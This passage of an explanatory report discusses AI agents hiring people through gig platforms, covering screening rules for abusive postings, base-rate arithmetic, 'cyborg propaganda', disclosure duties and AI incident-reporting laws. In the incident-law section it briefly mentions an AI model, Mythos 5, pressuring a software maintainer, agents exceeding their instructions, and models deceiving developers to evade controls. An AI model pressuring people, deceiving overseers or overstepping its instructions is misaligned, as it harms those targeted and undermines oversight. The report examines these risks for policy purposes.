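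Krook describes a "many hands" problem, in which responsibility becomes harder to trace as more parties take part in a decision. Detectives who start with one worker need the platform to tell them which account posted the job and what else it posted. They then need records from the agent's developer to learn what the user asked for. An early tip about a harmless-looking errand is much more useful if those records still exist.

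### Seven rules and 303 postings

Most of Mehta and Deshkumar's seven screening rules flagged wording, such as requests to create accounts or help with security codes. One flagged postings with many places and low pay.

Together the rules flagged 52 of the 303 postings, and the researchers judged 51 of those flags correct. The rule about places and pay flagged 35 postings, including the one false alarm. Without it, the other six rules would have missed at least 14 of the 52.

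These results overstate how well the rules work, because the researchers wrote the rules after labeling the same postings. They say this order kept the rules from influencing the labels, but it also let them fit the rules to postings they had already studied, so the rules may do much worse on new ones.

The labels weren't entirely independent. The rules caught two postings that one researcher had considered borderline, and the two researchers discussed them and counted both as security concerns. If they had decided otherwise, there would have been three false alarms. They also didn't count obvious tests and spam as false alarms.

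The number of true hits is also uncertain, because the paper's six classes of abuse contain only 35 postings, not 51. If only those 35 were abusive, 17 of the 52 flags were false alarms.

A fair test would apply the rules, unchanged, to new postings that other people had labeled without seeing what the rules flagged. Even so, the study shows that much of the early abuse was crude enough for simple rules to find, and that RentAHuman could have started screening at little cost.

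### Why most alarms could be false

Even a very accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms when the thing it looks for is rare. The researchers counted 252 harmless postings in the sample, and the rules flagged one of them. If the rules had the same false-alarm rate on a larger site where one posting in 1,000 is harmful, and caught every harmful one, about four in five flagged postings would be harmless.

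If one posting in 1,000 were harmful, the rules would flag it along with about four harmless ones (999 / 252), so only about one flag in five would be correct. In the original sample, 51 of 52 flags were correct, mainly because about one posting in six was abusive.

The table shows how the share of correct flags changes with how common harmful postings are. The last column uses the less favorable count of 17 false alarms among 268 harmless postings.

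| Harmful postings | Correct flags, at 1 false alarm per 252 | Correct flags, at 17 per 268 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 72% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% | 0.2% |

Nobody knows what share of postings are harmful, and the answer depends on what counts as harm. Postings that pay for social media follows may be common, while postings for errands for a planned attack are presumably very rare.

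Flags that are correct only one time in five can still be good enough if a person reviews them before the site acts. On a site with 10,000 postings a month, one moderator could read the 50 or so flagged postings and find the ten harmful ones. If the site automatically banned every flagged customer, it would ban 40 honest ones.

A second check can reduce false alarms. If it caught every harmful posting and flagged only one in 20 of the harmless ones that the first check had flagged, about five in six of the postings that failed both checks would be harmful. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Bursts and repeated templates, for example, tend to come from the same software, so finding both is weaker evidence than it appears.

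### When the accounts belong to real people

Many websites try to prevent abuse by checking whether an account belongs to a human or a bot. This check can't detect an agent that acts through people, because someone who photographs a notice for an agent is a real person with a real bank account and correctly passes.

*Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in politics under the name "cyborg propaganda". A central hub decides what a campaign should say. An AI then adapts the message to each participant's background and writing style, and the participants post their versions under their own names.

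Moderators could often recognize older campaigns by their identical messages or newly created accounts. When an agent recruits people to post, the accounts are genuine and the wording varies. Readers may assume that these people spoke up independently, when in fact they were recruited.

The paper is mainly a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how common such campaigns are or whether they change opinions. Some of its evidence comes from companies' own marketing. It also cites investigative reporting on LogiVote, a platform that writes comments for users to post and has had clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Organizations use these tools, so they aren't evidence of an AI agent running a campaign for its own ends.

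Kunst and colleagues propose overseeing the hub instead of the participants. A hub would have to register as a political committee and disclose its funding if it met three conditions: it writes or selects what people post, it ties their activity to a central instruction on timing and targets, and a political actor pays it. An agent that hires photographers would fall outside this test because no political actor is paying. But an overseer of a labor platform could similarly ask who writes the instructions, who sets the timing and who pays.

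Coordination by itself is not a sign of deception. According to the paper, scattered local activists may need such tools to be heard at all, and a tenants' association that asks 50 members to write to the council on the same day is doing nothing wrong. It matters more whether the participants can find out who is behind the request.

The paper also recommends giving independent researchers data on timing and on connections between accounts. The EU's Digital Services Act already provides for some access, though platforms have delayed or refused requests. The act's access rules apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which excludes a site the size of RentAHuman.

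### Telling workers who is asking

RentAHuman already records the channel through which each job arrived, so it could tell workers more without collecting new information. Mehta and Deshkumar propose showing workers that channel, requiring accurate labels and adding warnings to risky kinds of job.

Knowing the channel would help workers, but they still wouldn't know who decided to post a job or what the job is for. The name of a responsible person or company would often be more useful to them than the word "AI".

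The EU's AI Act already requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A July 2026 amendment postponed several other parts of the law but not this duty, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The duty seems to cover the phone interviews that the agent Mona held for the café in Stockholm, but it doesn't require the agent to explain its purpose. It also covers only direct contact. If an agent persuades a choir leader to ask the singers for help, the duty doesn't give the singers a right to learn that the idea came from an agent.

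The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can read. A platform could use such a mark to detect that a model had written a job posting. But many people use AI to write ordinary postings, so the platform could not tell from the mark who decided to hire somebody.

### Checking the customer

Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement* required everyone who registered, including customers, to give complete and accurate information, and allowed Amazon to ask for more to verify their identity. The agreement also applied to people who used the site by automated means.

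Other sites promise less. Taskrabbit's *Global Terms of Service* disclaim any control over whether tasks are legal or users are honest. The disclaimer mainly protects the company from liability, and Taskrabbit may still check users in practice. On its homepage in December 2026, RentAHuman told customers to check the verification on workers' profiles but didn't mention verifying customers.

A customer check establishes who holds an account, but a person who gives their real name may still intend harm. The check does give the police a starting point, and it lets a platform ask the account holder about an odd posting. If an agent has exceeded its instructions, contacting its owner may be enough, because the owner is likely to want it stopped.

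Crude checks also shut out honest people. The Iranian lawyer who wrote the JURIST commentary tried to register as a worker and was refused because jobs weren't available in Iran, before there was any task to assess. Identity checks on customers could exclude people in the same way if a platform judged them by nationality instead of by what they wanted done.

### Which incidents companies must report

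California, New York and the EU require AI companies to report certain incidents, but the rules focus on serious harm. They will usually not cover agents that have only started recruiting people.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
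| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Without undue delay |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, 10 after a possible death, 2 for widespread infringements |

*California Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first is tampering with or stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, if someone is hurt or killed as a result. The second is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside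 a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Mythos 5's attempt to pressure a software maintainer doesn't seem to fit any of these, because nobody was hurt and the model was deceiving outsiders, not its developer. An arson like the one in east London wouldn't fit either if a user had told an agent to arrange it. The fire injured nobody, the damage was far below $1 billion, and an agent that does what its user wants isn't out of control. If an agent exceeded its instructions and hired somebody who injured someone else, SB 53's rule on loss of control might apply, but the law doesn't define the term.

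New York's RAISE Act, finalized as State Senate bill *S. 8828*, uses the same four definitions. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they determine that it has happened or learn enough to reasonably believe that it has. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

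The EU's threshold is lower. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a single death, serious harm to one person's health, or serious damage to property. The definition also includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, which matters when a person acts on the system's behalf. A developer would still have to find out that its model had been involved.

In November 2025, the European Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. A code of practice sets out how to track and report incidents. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, signing the code is voluntary, but reporting is a legal duty.

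Article 73 covers other AI systems only if the Act classes them as high-risk. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* sets out the article's deadlines. The high-risk list includes systems for screening job applicants, so it could cover an agent that hires staff. However, the main duties for these systems won't apply until 2 December 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

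All of these reporting duties fall on companies that provide AI. A job platform that notices 30 postings about one person's daily routine has no duty under them to tell anyone, and neither does the bank. California and New York accept reports from the public, so a worker or a platform could use the same channel. But both states describe it as being for critical safety incidents, and a suspicious errand rarely qualifies as one.
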